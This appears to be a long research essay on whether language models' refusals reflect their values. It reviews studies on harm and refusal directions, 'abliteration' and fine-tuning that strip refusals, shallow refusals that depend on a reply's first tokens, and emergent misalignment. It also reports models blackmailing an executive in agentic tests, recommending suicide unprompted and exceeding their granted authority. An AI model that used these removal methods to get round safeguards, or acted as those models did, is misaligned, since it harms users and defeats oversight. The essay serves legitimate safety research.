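In Qwen2, recognition of harm also varied more by type of harm than refusal did. The harmfulness direction for requests about hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other types of harm. The corresponding refusal directions were more alike, with an average of 0.89.

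### The reply-inversion test

Scores like these show what the activations reflect, but the network might not use that information. To test whether it does, Zhao and colleagues used a method called steering, shifting the activations along a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction while each model ran. In Llama 3, steering along the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and steering along the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. Because both directions produced refusals, the experiment could not show that they have different functions.

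The reply-inversion test sets them against each other. The researchers added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A judgment that the request is harmful now leads to a word of agreement, while a bare tendency to decline leads to "No". Qwen2 gave these results:

| Request | Steering | Typical answer |
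|---|---|---|
| Harmless | none | No |
| Harmless | toward harmfulness | shifts to Certainly |
| Harmless | toward refusal | stays at No |
| Harmful | none | Certainly |
| Harmful | away from harmfulness | shifts to No |
| Harmful | away from refusal | stays at Certainly |

Steering along the harmfulness direction changed whether the model judged the request harmful, but steering along the refusal direction generally did not. If the refusal direction encoded a judgment of harm, the answer in the third row should have been "Certainly".

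When the researchers steered harmless requests away from refusal, however, the model tended to answer "Certainly", although nothing had made the requests more dangerous. The refusal direction seems to favor negative-sounding replies in general. This fits the conclusion that the direction carries surface signals more than an understanding of harm, but it also means that the test partly measures a tendency to answer "No". Zhao and colleagues call their work an existence proof and leave open whether networks might also encode harmfulness and refusal in other, more interleaved ways.

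### The same split in other models

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found the split between the harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families and extended the analysis to models with about 70 billion weights. The distance between the two directions varies by layer, and in a Llama model with 8 billion weights they are closest around layer 12 and far apart in the late layers.

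Chua and colleagues also examined activations while a model was writing its reply. Some jailbreaks had kept the model from representing the request as harmful, but a harm signal appeared during the harmful reply, and the model kept writing. They derived this signal by comparing harmful replies with replies to harmless requests, so part of it may reflect subject matter. If the rest is recognition of harm, a model can represent its own output as harmful and still produce it.

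Differences between languages also suggest that refusal is a separate step from recognizing harm. Chat models often refuse less reliably in languages with less training data. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B answered an average of 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. The paper mainly studies Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages, which seems to recognize harm in the Indian languages too. In its middle layers, the harmfulness directions for five Indian languages have a cosine of about 0.9 with the English one, although the English signal is stronger. The change that accompanies a refusal occurs mostly in the last layers and is almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction.

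In Sarvam-30B, recognizing harm can cause refusal, but it does so over the course of the reply. When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harmfulness signal in a single pass through the network, the boost to refusal words faded within about two layers. When they strengthened the signal again at every new token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had been answering and only 4% of the harmless ones. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and models that don't may work differently.

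### When the refusal step forms

Most developers release only the finished model, so it is hard to see when a refusal gate forms, but the developers of OLMo-3 also released copies from many points in training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, used these copies to follow a small set of directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. The directions formed in pretraining. Their cosine similarity with the fully pretrained version was already 0.869 after 1,000 steps and reached 0.999 by the end. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and the later stages of post-training left them almost unchanged.

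OLMo-3's refusal direction, by contrast, formed mostly during post-training, after the model had acquired nearly all of its moral knowledge. The base model had a counterpart, but its cosine similarity with the final direction was only 0.155, about twice what a comparable random direction would give. That similarity did not increase in the later part of pretraining.

Reblitz-Richardson then tested which information the gate uses by swapping parts of the activations between matched requests. Moral judgments drew on a broad range of moral content, while refusals responded mostly to a single harm signal. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral directions. This causal test covered only one model and 42 pairs of requests, and a smaller comparison across models had mixed results. Llama's refusals did respond to broad moral content. In GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from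 OpenAI, the model's written reasoning could either lead it to refuse or stop it from refusing.

Removing OLMo-3's refusals would therefore show little about what pretraining joined together. The split between recognizing harm and refusing also doesn't count against Soares, who expected good moral judgment alongside bad behavior.

### Refusals that depend on their first words

Refusals also tend to begin with the same few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the chat version of Llama 2 was given 330 harmful requests, 96% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful replies to 69% of the same requests. When the researchers inserted "I cannot" at the start of its replies, that share fell to 16%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it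 fell to 2%. The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way rarely go on to help. So post-training can make a model look safe by changing little more than how its replies begin.

To check whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the chat model's next-token probabilities with the base model's at each point of a harmful reply. The probabilities differed a lot for the first few tokens and much less after that. A formula makes the weakness clear. If x is a request and h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on are the tokens of a harmful reply h, then

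P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

The chance that a model gives a harmful reply is the chance that the reply starts in a harmful way multiplied by the chance that the model continues once it has started. Training can push this product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor, while the second can stay as high as it was in the base model.

Usual training methods do little to discourage this shortcut. People who write example refusals refuse from the start rather than begin to help and stop halfway. In reinforcement learning, a model that refuses immediately almost never produces a harmful opening, so it isn't penalized for what it would have written next.

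The shortcut also helps explain why removal can take so little effort. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the model's behavior most on the first few tokens of a reply, and six steps raised Llama 2's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on the same kind of data with a training objective that kept the first five tokens close to the original model's behavior, the rate was 4.6%. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could use such an objective, but this doesn't protect against someone who has the weights and can choose a different objective.

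They also tried to make safety training affect more than the first few tokens of a reply. They trained the Llama 2 chat model on 256 examples in which a reply starts out harmful, then turns into a refusal. The harmful part was up to 100 tokens long, and they left it out in half of the training cases. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful, and its scores on standard tests barely changed. Before this training, the model continued harmfully 42% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful reply, and 57% of the time when given forty. Afterwards, the rates were 2.8% and 4.5%.

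Shallow refusals therefore result partly from the examples developers use. But the deeper refusals also failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmful data. The earlier training had taught it to refuse at more points in a reply but had not given it a new reason to refuse.

### More than an on-off switch

Refusal is more complex than a single direction that turns it on and off. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compares two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights. When the model declines a harmful request, it talks about danger and the law. When it declines to reveal its own instructions, it is more likely to say that it is only a language model. The directions for the two kinds of request are about 75 degrees apart. When the researchers suppressed internal features aligned with harmful requests, the model refused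 55% of harmful requests instead of 100%, but it still refused every question about its instructions. When they suppressed features aligned with questions about its instructions, it refused only 35% of those questions and still refused 95% of harmful requests.

When steered along the harmful-request direction while answering questions about its instructions, the model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its use of phrases about harm and illegality rose about fourfold, from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Steering along random directions with the same strength had no such effect. In a related experiment, the model used the language of a safety refusal in response to a harmless request, warning a user who wanted to learn Spanish that learning a language is "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

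Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the single direction mixes several components, some of which encode the form a refusal takes as well as whether the model refuses. Their evidence comes from one model family and two kinds of refusal, with only ten prompts in the wording experiment. Their list of harm phrases also included stock formulas such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase may just reflect more stock refusals. Joad and colleagues, whom they cite, found separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, and steering along any of them produced refusals about equally well. One direction can therefore be enough to control refusal even though refusal has several parts. Similarly, Hase and colleagues could overwrite a fact in layers that did not seem to store it.

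### A restriction on outputs or a part of good values

In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) distinguish alignment from what they call capability control, and this distinction may help explain why refusals are so easy to remove. Alignment, in their sense, means following human intent and values, so it depends on context. An explanation that suits a classroom may be wrong elsewhere. Capability control means setting hard limits on what a model will do or provide, regardless of context. On their account, a model should not give anyone detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, whatever the reason.

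Developers usually pursue both goals in the same post-training. Siddiqui and colleagues think developers should separate the two, because people can get around context-sensitive judgment by inventing a context. They would place limits in the training data, in the network and in outside filters on requests and replies, since each of these fails differently. They also distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it, and consider refusal training mostly suppression.

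If a refusal gate restricts outputs the way a time lock restricts access to a bank vault, we should expect it to be detachable, because it can stop certain outputs without sharing much with the model's skills or its other preferences. A time lock keeps even the manager from opening the vault at night. It works the same whether or not the staff are honest, so breaking it reveals nothing about their honesty. Similarly, removing the refusal gate shows that the restriction was weak, which matters a great deal for misuse, but it shows little about whether training joined the model's values to its competence.

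This account fits the evidence from OLMo-3 fairly well, since the gate there formed late and responded mainly to one signal. But developers have generally treated refusal training as part of alignment. Optimists who counted refusals as evidence of good values while the refusals worked can't consistently dismiss them as only a gate once someone has removed them.

The opposing view is that refusing to help with harm is part of having good values. A chemist who sells poison to a man she knows is planning a murder has bad values, however kind she is to her other customers. On this view, evidence that a model registers harm and then helps makes its values look worse, because it rules out ignorance as an excuse. Siddiqui and colleagues discuss a related position they call "Alignment Sufficiency," which holds that a fully aligned model would restrain itself and need no separate limits. They answer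 that a well-meaning model could still fall for a false story, so developers need a hard limit as a backstop. That is a good reason to have one, but it doesn't answer the point about the chemist, who knew about the murder plan and should have refused without any such limit.

I think the opposing view is right about what good values require, but it is less clear that these models' refusals are an example of them. A person who declines out of concern for a victim usually shows that concern in other ways too, such as warning someone or suggesting a safer course. The finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate representations doesn't settle whether the models have this concern, because people also recognize a wrong before they decide what to do about it, and sometimes do it anyway. A better test is whether removing refusal changes how a model behaves when there is nothing to refuse. If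 its refusals express a wider concern about harm, and removing them also removes that concern, the model should give worse advice and make worse choices in ordinary situations. If they only restrict outputs, the rest of its conduct should stay much the same.

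## What a model values after its refusals are removed

Two studies from 2026 compared models before and after an edit that removed their refusals, on tasks with little or nothing to refuse. The models judged moral scenarios in one study and forecast share prices in the other.

### Moral judgment before and after the edit

Reblitz-Richardson traced OLMo-3's moral directions to pretraining and its refusal gate to post-training. Reblitz-Richardson also tried to remove the refusals from three models by editing a small part of their weights to suppress the refusal direction.

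The study derived its moral directions from three collections of text: stories about everyday actions, fables, and short statements about behavior. For each collection, Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the average activations for neutral texts from the average for moral ones. In one illustrative pair, a driver in the moral text stops to help a fallen cyclist, while in the neutral text he slows down behind a cyclist and waits for the light to change. These directions had settled by the end of pretraining, so the model already had a stable way of representing that a text has moral content, but this doesn't show that it favored helping cyclists. The refusal gate's weak counterpart in the base model is likewise only a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

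Two of the measures compared the network's internals before and after the edit. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the activations, distinguished moral from neutral content with 100% accuracy both times. The moral content also occupied five separate dimensions both times. However, the probe is probably too easy a test to reveal moderate damage, since it had already scored 100% at each of 25 stages of OLMo-3's training.

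The more demanding measure was behavioral. Each model judged 48 moral scenarios by choosing among fixed answers:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Moral judgments correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81% |
| Llama 3.1 | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60% |

On a different set of requests, which included borderline ones, OLMo-3's refusals fell from 25% to 0%, while its moral judgment score went from 75% to 73%. The moral judgment test has 48 scenarios, so one answer is worth about two percentage points, and none of the changes in OLMo-3's score amounts to more than two answers. Qwen lost three answers, which is within the range that edits along random directions produced. Both models stopped refusing and their moral judgment stayed about the same, although a test this short could miss a small loss.

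OLMo-3 is also a rather easy case. When Reblitz-Richardson gave it requests of increasing severity, from planning a monthly budget to laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale, it refused no more than about 17% of requests even at the most severe level. The refusals of a model that refuses so little may not have reflected much concern about harm to begin with.

The outcome also depends on the method used to suppress the direction. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the same refusal direction from OLMo-3's activations at one layer, without changing its weights, refusals rose from 62% to 78%. The model newly refused 33 of 100 harmful requests and newly answered 17, and its text remained fluent. Removing random directions instead changed none of these decisions. So removing the refusal direction does not always reduce refusals, even in a model where one edit can eliminate them.

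In the same experiment, removing the direction that separates approving from disapproving moral verdicts raised refusals by 12 points, with a 95% interval of 6 to 19. The model refused twelve requests it had previously answered and answered none it had previously refused. There is therefore some link from moral judgment to refusal in OLMo-3, but Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether moral content influences the decision to refuse or whether the edit merely affected another direction close to the refusal mechanism.

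### What the patching test measures

The edit shows that OLMo-3 can judge without refusing, but not what the model was responding to when it did refuse. Reblitz-Richardson investigated that with patching, a method that swaps activations between matched requests.

The requests in each pair are alike except in their moral character. One might ask for help embezzling money from an employer, and its partner for help managing the employer's money honestly. The network processes both. The researcher then copies activations from one run into the other and measures how far the internal refusal signal moves. After that comes a restricted copy, which transfers only the part of the activations that lies along k moral directions. The result is a ratio:

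R(k) = movement after copying k moral directions / movement after copying everything

If R(k) is near 1, those moral directions contain nearly everything the signal responds to. If it is near 0, they contain almost nothing. Reblitz-Richardson calculated the ratio for the refusal signal and for the signal that precedes a moral verdict:

| Moral directions copied (k) | Refusal signal | Moral verdict signal |
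|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Copying a single harm direction moved the refusal signal by 0.33 of the full amount, at least as much as copying all 16 moral directions did. As more moral directions are copied, the moral verdict keeps moving further, but the refusal signal stops responding after the first few. This is the main evidence for the claim that OLMo-3's refusals respond mostly to a cue for harm, which would explain why the edit didn't change the model's moral judgment.

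The evidence for that claim is weaker than the table suggests. At k = 16, the 95% interval for refusal runs from 0.13 to 0.41, clearly below 0.66. But a direct comparison of how much the two signals depend on moral content gave a difference of 0.21 with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so the true difference could be zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling this would take about 140 pairs of requests, more than three times as many as the study had. The ratios also describe internal signals, which don't always change what the model writes. Reblitz-Richardson preregistered the main tests and published the data, but the study has one author and ran the full patching sweep on only one model, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

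### Llama's exception

Llama 3.1 behaved differently in both parts of the study. The same kind of edit only halved its refusals, and it judged seven fewer of the 48 moral scenarios correctly. If each scenario had two possible answers, guessing would get 24 right, so Llama's score fell from 12 above guessing to 5 above.

General damage to the network is an unlikely cause. Edits of the same size along random directions left Llama's moral judgment at about 75%, and so did removing a direction related to the assistant's style of speaking. At half strength, the edit had already lowered Llama's moral judgment by about 8 points (95% interval 2 to 17), though the model still refused 90% of harmful requests.

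Patching suggests that Llama's refusals draw on most of the same moral content as its moral judgments, so an edit aimed at its refusals removes some of that content too. Copying Llama's moral directions at a middle layer moved its refusal signal by 0.85 of the full amount and its moral verdict signal by 0.79. Copying the harm direction alone moved the refusal signal by only 0.59. The moral directions had smaller effects at the same layer in OLMo-3, where they moved the refusal signal by 0.43 and the verdict signal by 0.53.

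This result gives some support to the case for coupling. In Llama, part of the safety behavior appears to share components with moral judgment, and trying to remove it was less successful and also impaired the model's moral judgment. The result also suggests that developers could try training a model to base its refusals on more of what it knows about right and wrong.

But the pattern comes from very few models, and they differ in developer, size and training as well as in what their refusals respond to. Any of these differences could explain why Llama's refusals are harder to remove. Qwen fits the pattern poorly. Its refusals responded to more than the harm cue (0.54 against 0.38), yet the edit eliminated them and barely changed its judgment. Nineteen pairs of requests were too few to show whether Qwen is closer to OLMo-3 or to Llama.

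No single direction removed GPT-OSS's refusals, even though its refusal direction mostly tracks harm, as in OLMo-3. The best attempt that left its text coherent reversed only 4% of refusals, and another reversed 88% but made the output nonsense. Relying on a narrow cue therefore isn't enough to make refusals easy to remove. GPT-OSS's refusals may be spread over the reasoning it writes before it answers, which could explain why they were harder to remove.

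Reblitz-Richardson therefore describes the link between broad moral content and resistance to removal as a correlation. A better test would be to train two versions of one base model, one to refuse for narrower reasons and the other for broader ones, and apply the same edit to both. It would also help to give Llama non-moral questions in the same format, since the edit might have disturbed how it chooses among fixed answers.

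### Forecasts with nothing to refuse

Moral questions are still fairly closely related to refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for changes much less related to it. Abliteration is the common name for editing a refusal direction out of a model's weights. Its promoters call it surgical, meaning that it removes the refusals and leaves everything else unchanged.

The task came from a simulated investment fund in which each model played the research director. The model read analysts' reports and the transcript of a debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then bet on whether the share price would go up or down. It also chose a time horizon, rated its confidence from 0 to 1, and wrote a sentence criticizing its own decision. Whether a share price rises or falls in a given week is close to a coin flip, so a steady difference between two models that read the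 same evidence reflects inclination rather than skill.

Fafuła tested Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, each in its original form and in an edited version. Both edited versions came from the same publisher of uncensored models. Each version made five forecasts a week for each of 60 companies over 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600. The original models never refused to make a forecast, so any change the edit made to the forecasts was an off-target effect.

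| Change after the edit (95% interval) | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise, in percentage points | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of self-criticism, in words | +4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |

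Share prices tend to move together within a week, so Fafuła calculated these intervals using the 18 weeks, rather than the thousands of forecasts, as independent observations.

Both edited models' forecasts became more optimistic. Gemma's stated confidence fell by a tiny but consistent amount, while Qwen's rose sharply. The share of Qwen's forecasts that used a one-week horizon also fell, from about 95% to about 55%. Both edited models were about as consistent as the originals when they forecast the same case five times, so Gemma did not become less decisive even though its stated confidence fell.

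The market rose during most of the period, but that does not explain why the edited versions were more optimistic. Both versions of each model saw the same market, and the edited versions were also more optimistic in the weeks when it fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. The edited versions had not simply become worse at following instructions either. All four models always produced valid answers, and the two versions of Qwen were practically identical on Fafuła's other checks. The edited Gemma did slip on one check. In 85% of its forecasts, down from 95%, it named a concrete price or level that would change its view. The added optimism also did not come with better forecasting. Among the large companies, the edited Gemma gained an average of 0.57% in rising weeks and lost 0.61% in falling ones, as one would expect from a model that predicts rises more often.

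Software problems nearly spoiled the comparison twice. In a pilot, the original and edited models had been compressed by different methods, and the edited one no longer seemed to express doubts. That difference did not appear with clean copies. In the main study, the edited Gemma had an outdated chat template that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded the entire run and collected the data again.

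### The departures from the plan

Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting data, and only the prediction that edited models would be more optimistic held up as registered. Another was that edited models would less often state a confidence of 0.45 or lower. Hardly any forecast by any model was that low, so the test could show very little. Fafuła then tried a cutoff of 0.60, and Gemma's share of low-confidence forecasts rose from 16% to 30% after editing, contrary to the prediction.

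The remaining prediction concerned words of doubt in the self-criticism. The plan required Fafuła to fix the list of these words before the run, but he fixed it afterwards, so the result is exploratory. The result also depends on which words are on the list. Both edited models used fewer words about risk and uncertainty but more words such as "although". When Fafuła counted both kinds together, the total rose for Gemma and fell for Qwen.

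The other departures from the plan look harmless. The plan was to add 40 mid-sized companies only if the 20 large ones showed some effect. Fafuła made that decision partly on Gemma data that later had to be removed, but the clean data also met the condition. Fafuła also analyzed individual forecasts grouped by week instead of one consensus forecast per company, which makes the intervals more conservative.

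The optimism finding is solid for these two models and this task, but its cause is less certain. Fafuła compared original models with refusal-edited ones but did not test an equally large edit along a random direction, so any edit of that size might have caused some of the change. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, random edits barely affected moral judgment, which counts somewhat against this explanation, though the models and the task differed. The publisher also hasn't made its exact procedure public.

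The refusal direction may carry a general pull toward negative answers. If so, removing it could make a model say "up" more often without changing its values. When Zhao and colleagues steered a model away from refusal, it became more likely to answer "Certainly", even to harmless requests. Fafuła acknowledges that the shift might be general positivity and suggests testing this outside finance. Confidence moved in opposite directions, so a simple loss of inhibition can't explain all the results, but a weaker pull toward negative answers could still explain the optimism.

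Removing a model's refusals leaves other inclinations in place. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that a bias about Taiwan remains after the removal and that it depends on the script the question is written in. An uncensored model may therefore answer a political question it used to decline and still slant the answer.

### Judging and caring

The edit that removed refusals also changed the forecasts of two of these models and reduced Llama's moral judgment. Defenders of the coupling claim therefore cannot accurately say that the edit removed only the refusal mechanism and left the models' values intact. They can make the weaker claim that the values that matter survived, and the best evidence for it is that moral judgment held steady in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5.

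The problem is the same as with Millidge's argument, because judging an act wrong is different from caring whether it happens. *ManagerBench* (2025) shows the difference in unedited models. It gives a model business decisions in which the option that best serves the company's goal may harm people. People rated which of two options was more harmful, on a scale where 1 means that the goal-serving option is much worse and 4 is neutral, and their average rating was 2.14. The models' average ratings ranged from 1.07 to 2.99, so they recognized the harm about as well as people did. Many of them chose the harmful option anyway.

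Reblitz-Richardson found something similar in OLMo-3 before any edit. The model complied with 77% of requests when it registered their moral content and 73% when it didn't, so registering that content had almost no bearing on whether it helped. An unchanged score for moral judgment after the edit can't show that the model still cares, because a model that never cared would get the same score.

The edit did change the models' behavior. Compliance with borderline requests rose from 75% to 100% in OLMo-3 and from 70% to 95% in Llama. A model that used to refuse to help an embezzler and now helps him has lost at least a small value disposition, even though it would still call embezzlement wrong.

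The best reply is that complying with a harmful request differs from seeking harm. A print shop that accepts every order will sometimes print hateful pamphlets, which is bad, but nobody would expect the owner to write and hand out such pamphlets on her day off. Similarly, a model that has lost its refusals may do harm only when someone asks for it. Soares worried about systems that pursue the wrong things on their own, and compliance alone is not evidence of that.

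This seems right, and it shows that the edited model isn't malicious, or at least that nobody has proved it is. But the coupling claim needs a model that avoids harm when the choice is its own, and compliance with harmful requests doesn't reveal whether a model would. The shop owner may dislike the pamphlets and print them as a matter of policy, or she may not care what they say. To find out which, one would have to watch what she does when nobody has placed an order.

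### Models trained only to be helpful

Developers sometimes train versions of their models that lack refusals from the start, and these partly show what a model does unasked. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested such a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI had filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of this version's post-training examples, then used a reward model to train it to answer every request.

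The researchers asked the model 44 questions, on subjects from health problems and dangerous activities to what it would do as ruler of the world, and graded the answers for malice and for encouraging illegal or unethical acts. About 7% of the answers failed. In around half of those, a user had asked a benign question about a problem in their life, and the model recommended suicide and explained how to do it. Most of the rest were lists of insults that nobody had requested or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. The model showed no general misalignment outside these few areas.

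The suicide recommendations are hard to reconcile with the print-shop reply, because the users hadn't asked for anything harmful. But the loss of refusals probably isn't the only cause. The model had also been trained to give cruel insults and self-harm instructions on request, and Wang and colleagues think that this behavior spread to ordinary questions. Removing refusals by further training on harmful examples also teaches a model such answers, so it may carry a similar risk, whereas editing out a refusal direction doesn't teach them. The two methods could therefore produce models that refuse equally often but treat a user in distress quite differently.

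The absence of general misalignment mildly supports the weaker defense. A model can learn to answer everything without showing, at least in a chat, any desire to rule the world. But these were single replies to questions, and a model with tools and a long task has many more chances to do harm that nobody requested.

### The missing experiment

An agent is a model that takes actions over many steps, such as sending emails or running programs. Researchers can put an agent in a situation where harmful conduct would help it reach its goal and see what it does. In the best-known example, from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude controls the email account of a fictional company and faces being shut down. The emails contain personal information that it could use to blackmail an executive, though nobody asks it to do so.

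UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs such unprompted tests for sabotage of AI research. It also tests whether a model will continue sabotage that is already under way. It considers the unprompted tests the most direct evidence of what a model will attempt spontaneously.

Running unprompted agent tests on a model before and after removing its refusals would settle much of this dispute, but apparently nobody has published such an experiment. Developers could do it fairly easily. Anthropic, for one, already makes helpful-only versions of Claude during training to measure dangerous capabilities. Those versions differ from the released model in more than their refusals, so an edited copy of an open model would be a cleaner comparison.

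Removing refusals may change little about how an agent acts. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusal was designed for harmful content and was never suited to harmful actions. The text of a recipe shows whether it is dangerous, but whether deleting a file is harmful depends on who authorized it. They report that in ordinary use, even leading models exceed the authority they have been given. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) fits this view. All four models tested in its simulated tasks with tools scored poorly on safety at the outset, even though they had been through safety training. If refusals never restrained these agents, removing them should not change how they act.

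Evidence from Claude suggests the opposite. Anthropic added descriptions of tools to existing safety-training environments. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools didn't help answer them. This change substantially reduced misconduct in agent tasks. So training a model in how to respond to requests can also affect what it does without being asked. If part of that effect depends on the refusal direction, removing that direction would undo that part.

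Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so on the same evaluation. It also warns that training on situations similar to a test can suppress misconduct there without improving behavior elsewhere. An experiment that removes refusals would therefore need to test the model in situations unlike any it saw in training. It would need a random edit of the same size for comparison, which Fafuła's study lacked, and a measure of competence, because a model that could no longer plan blackmail would also appear well behaved.

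Small open models would be suitable subjects. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* tested seven of them in the blackmail scenario. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed the executive in 28% of runs, Ministral 8B in 18% and Llama 3.1 70B in 3%, while three models never did. A starting rate like Ministral's leaves room for the rate to rise or fall. About 280 runs of each version of the model would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 18% to 28% at the usual 5% significance threshold.

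Microsoft's Phi-4 might be the most informative model to test. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* reports that two of the other models blackmailed in 61–68% of runs when the instructions explicitly allowed the use of personal information. Phi-4 considered using its leverage in 56% of runs but blackmailed only once. Something in its training kept it from acting on the opportunity, and removing its refusals would show whether that was the refusal mechanism.

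## Cheap changes to broad dispositions

Defenders of the coupling claim can answer most of the removal results by saying that a refusal gate is not the same as a model's values. That answer works only if the values are harder to change than the gate. Critics' stronger argument is that a few thousand training examples can change how a model behaves on questions where there is nothing to refuse, while most of its skill survives. If that is right, this distinction does not defend the coupling claim, because an outsider can change both the gate and the values with little training.

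### Emergent misalignment

The main evidence is emergent misalignment, which is bad behavior across many subjects that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security hole. Afterwards, when asked about subjects other than programming, the model sometimes proposed violence as a way to make quick money or argued that humans should be eradicated.

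How often it did so depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the best-known figure, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The better estimate is 6%, the rate on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance. A copy of GPT-4o trained on secure code did not develop the problem, so training on code is not enough to cause it.

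Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found more misconduct on all six of their tests. Deception rose the most, by 23 percentage points. They also asked models to finish neutral sentences, such as one that begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. The prompt contains no harmful request, so a refusal gate doesn't obviously explain the difference.

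Wang and colleagues have more direct evidence that the effect isn't just a loss of refusals. When they trained the helpful-only version of GPT-4o on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did, even though it had never had refusal training.

The effect is far from universal, though. Of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both of their training runs, and both have more than 200 billion weights. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12. That result is less surprising than it sounds, because a model that has learned to endanger patients will do badly on test questions about human safety.

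### What happened to skill

The critics' argument also requires skill to survive, and Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested this across eight open models and 13 sets of training data. They measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If r is the rate of some misconduct before training and r′ the rate afterwards, they report the shift as

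Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

This is the share of the remaining room for misconduct that training used up. A model that deceived in 50% of cases before training and in 75% afterwards has a Δ of 0.5. For capability they used tests of science knowledge, arithmetic word problems and following instructions. The table gives averages over the 13 sets of training data:

| Model | Average shift toward misconduct (Δ) | Capability, change in points | Coherent answers, change in points |
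|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Llama 3.3 is the best case for the critics, since its conduct got much worse while it lost less than two points of capability. Ministral is a weaker case, because it shifted the most but also lost the most capability, and some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Every model that shifted substantially also gave more incoherent answers, which Domingues and colleagues left out of the misconduct scores.

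The two newest models, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, barely changed on average. Domingues and colleagues suspect a technical cause for Qwen3.8, because they trained small add-ons instead of all the network's weights, and in this model the add-ons left much of the network untouched. Gemma 4 became clearly more deceptive (Δ = 0.425) despite the small average change. So the premise that skill survives is roughly true, though the answers get somewhat worse in ways that exam scores don't show.

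### A handful of features, and a quick reversal

Wang and colleagues looked for what training on bad advice had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a second network to break the model's activations down into 2.1 million candidate directions, or features, and compared these before and after the training. They then steered the model along each of the 1,000 features that had become more active, and found ten that controlled misconduct most strongly. Steering the original model along these ten produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models the opposite way suppressed such answers.

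The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Among the models they examined, the rise in the toxic persona feature's activation was enough to distinguish every misaligned model from every aligned one. The written reasoning of reasoning models rewarded for bad answers sometimes included references to a character, such as a "bad boy persona".

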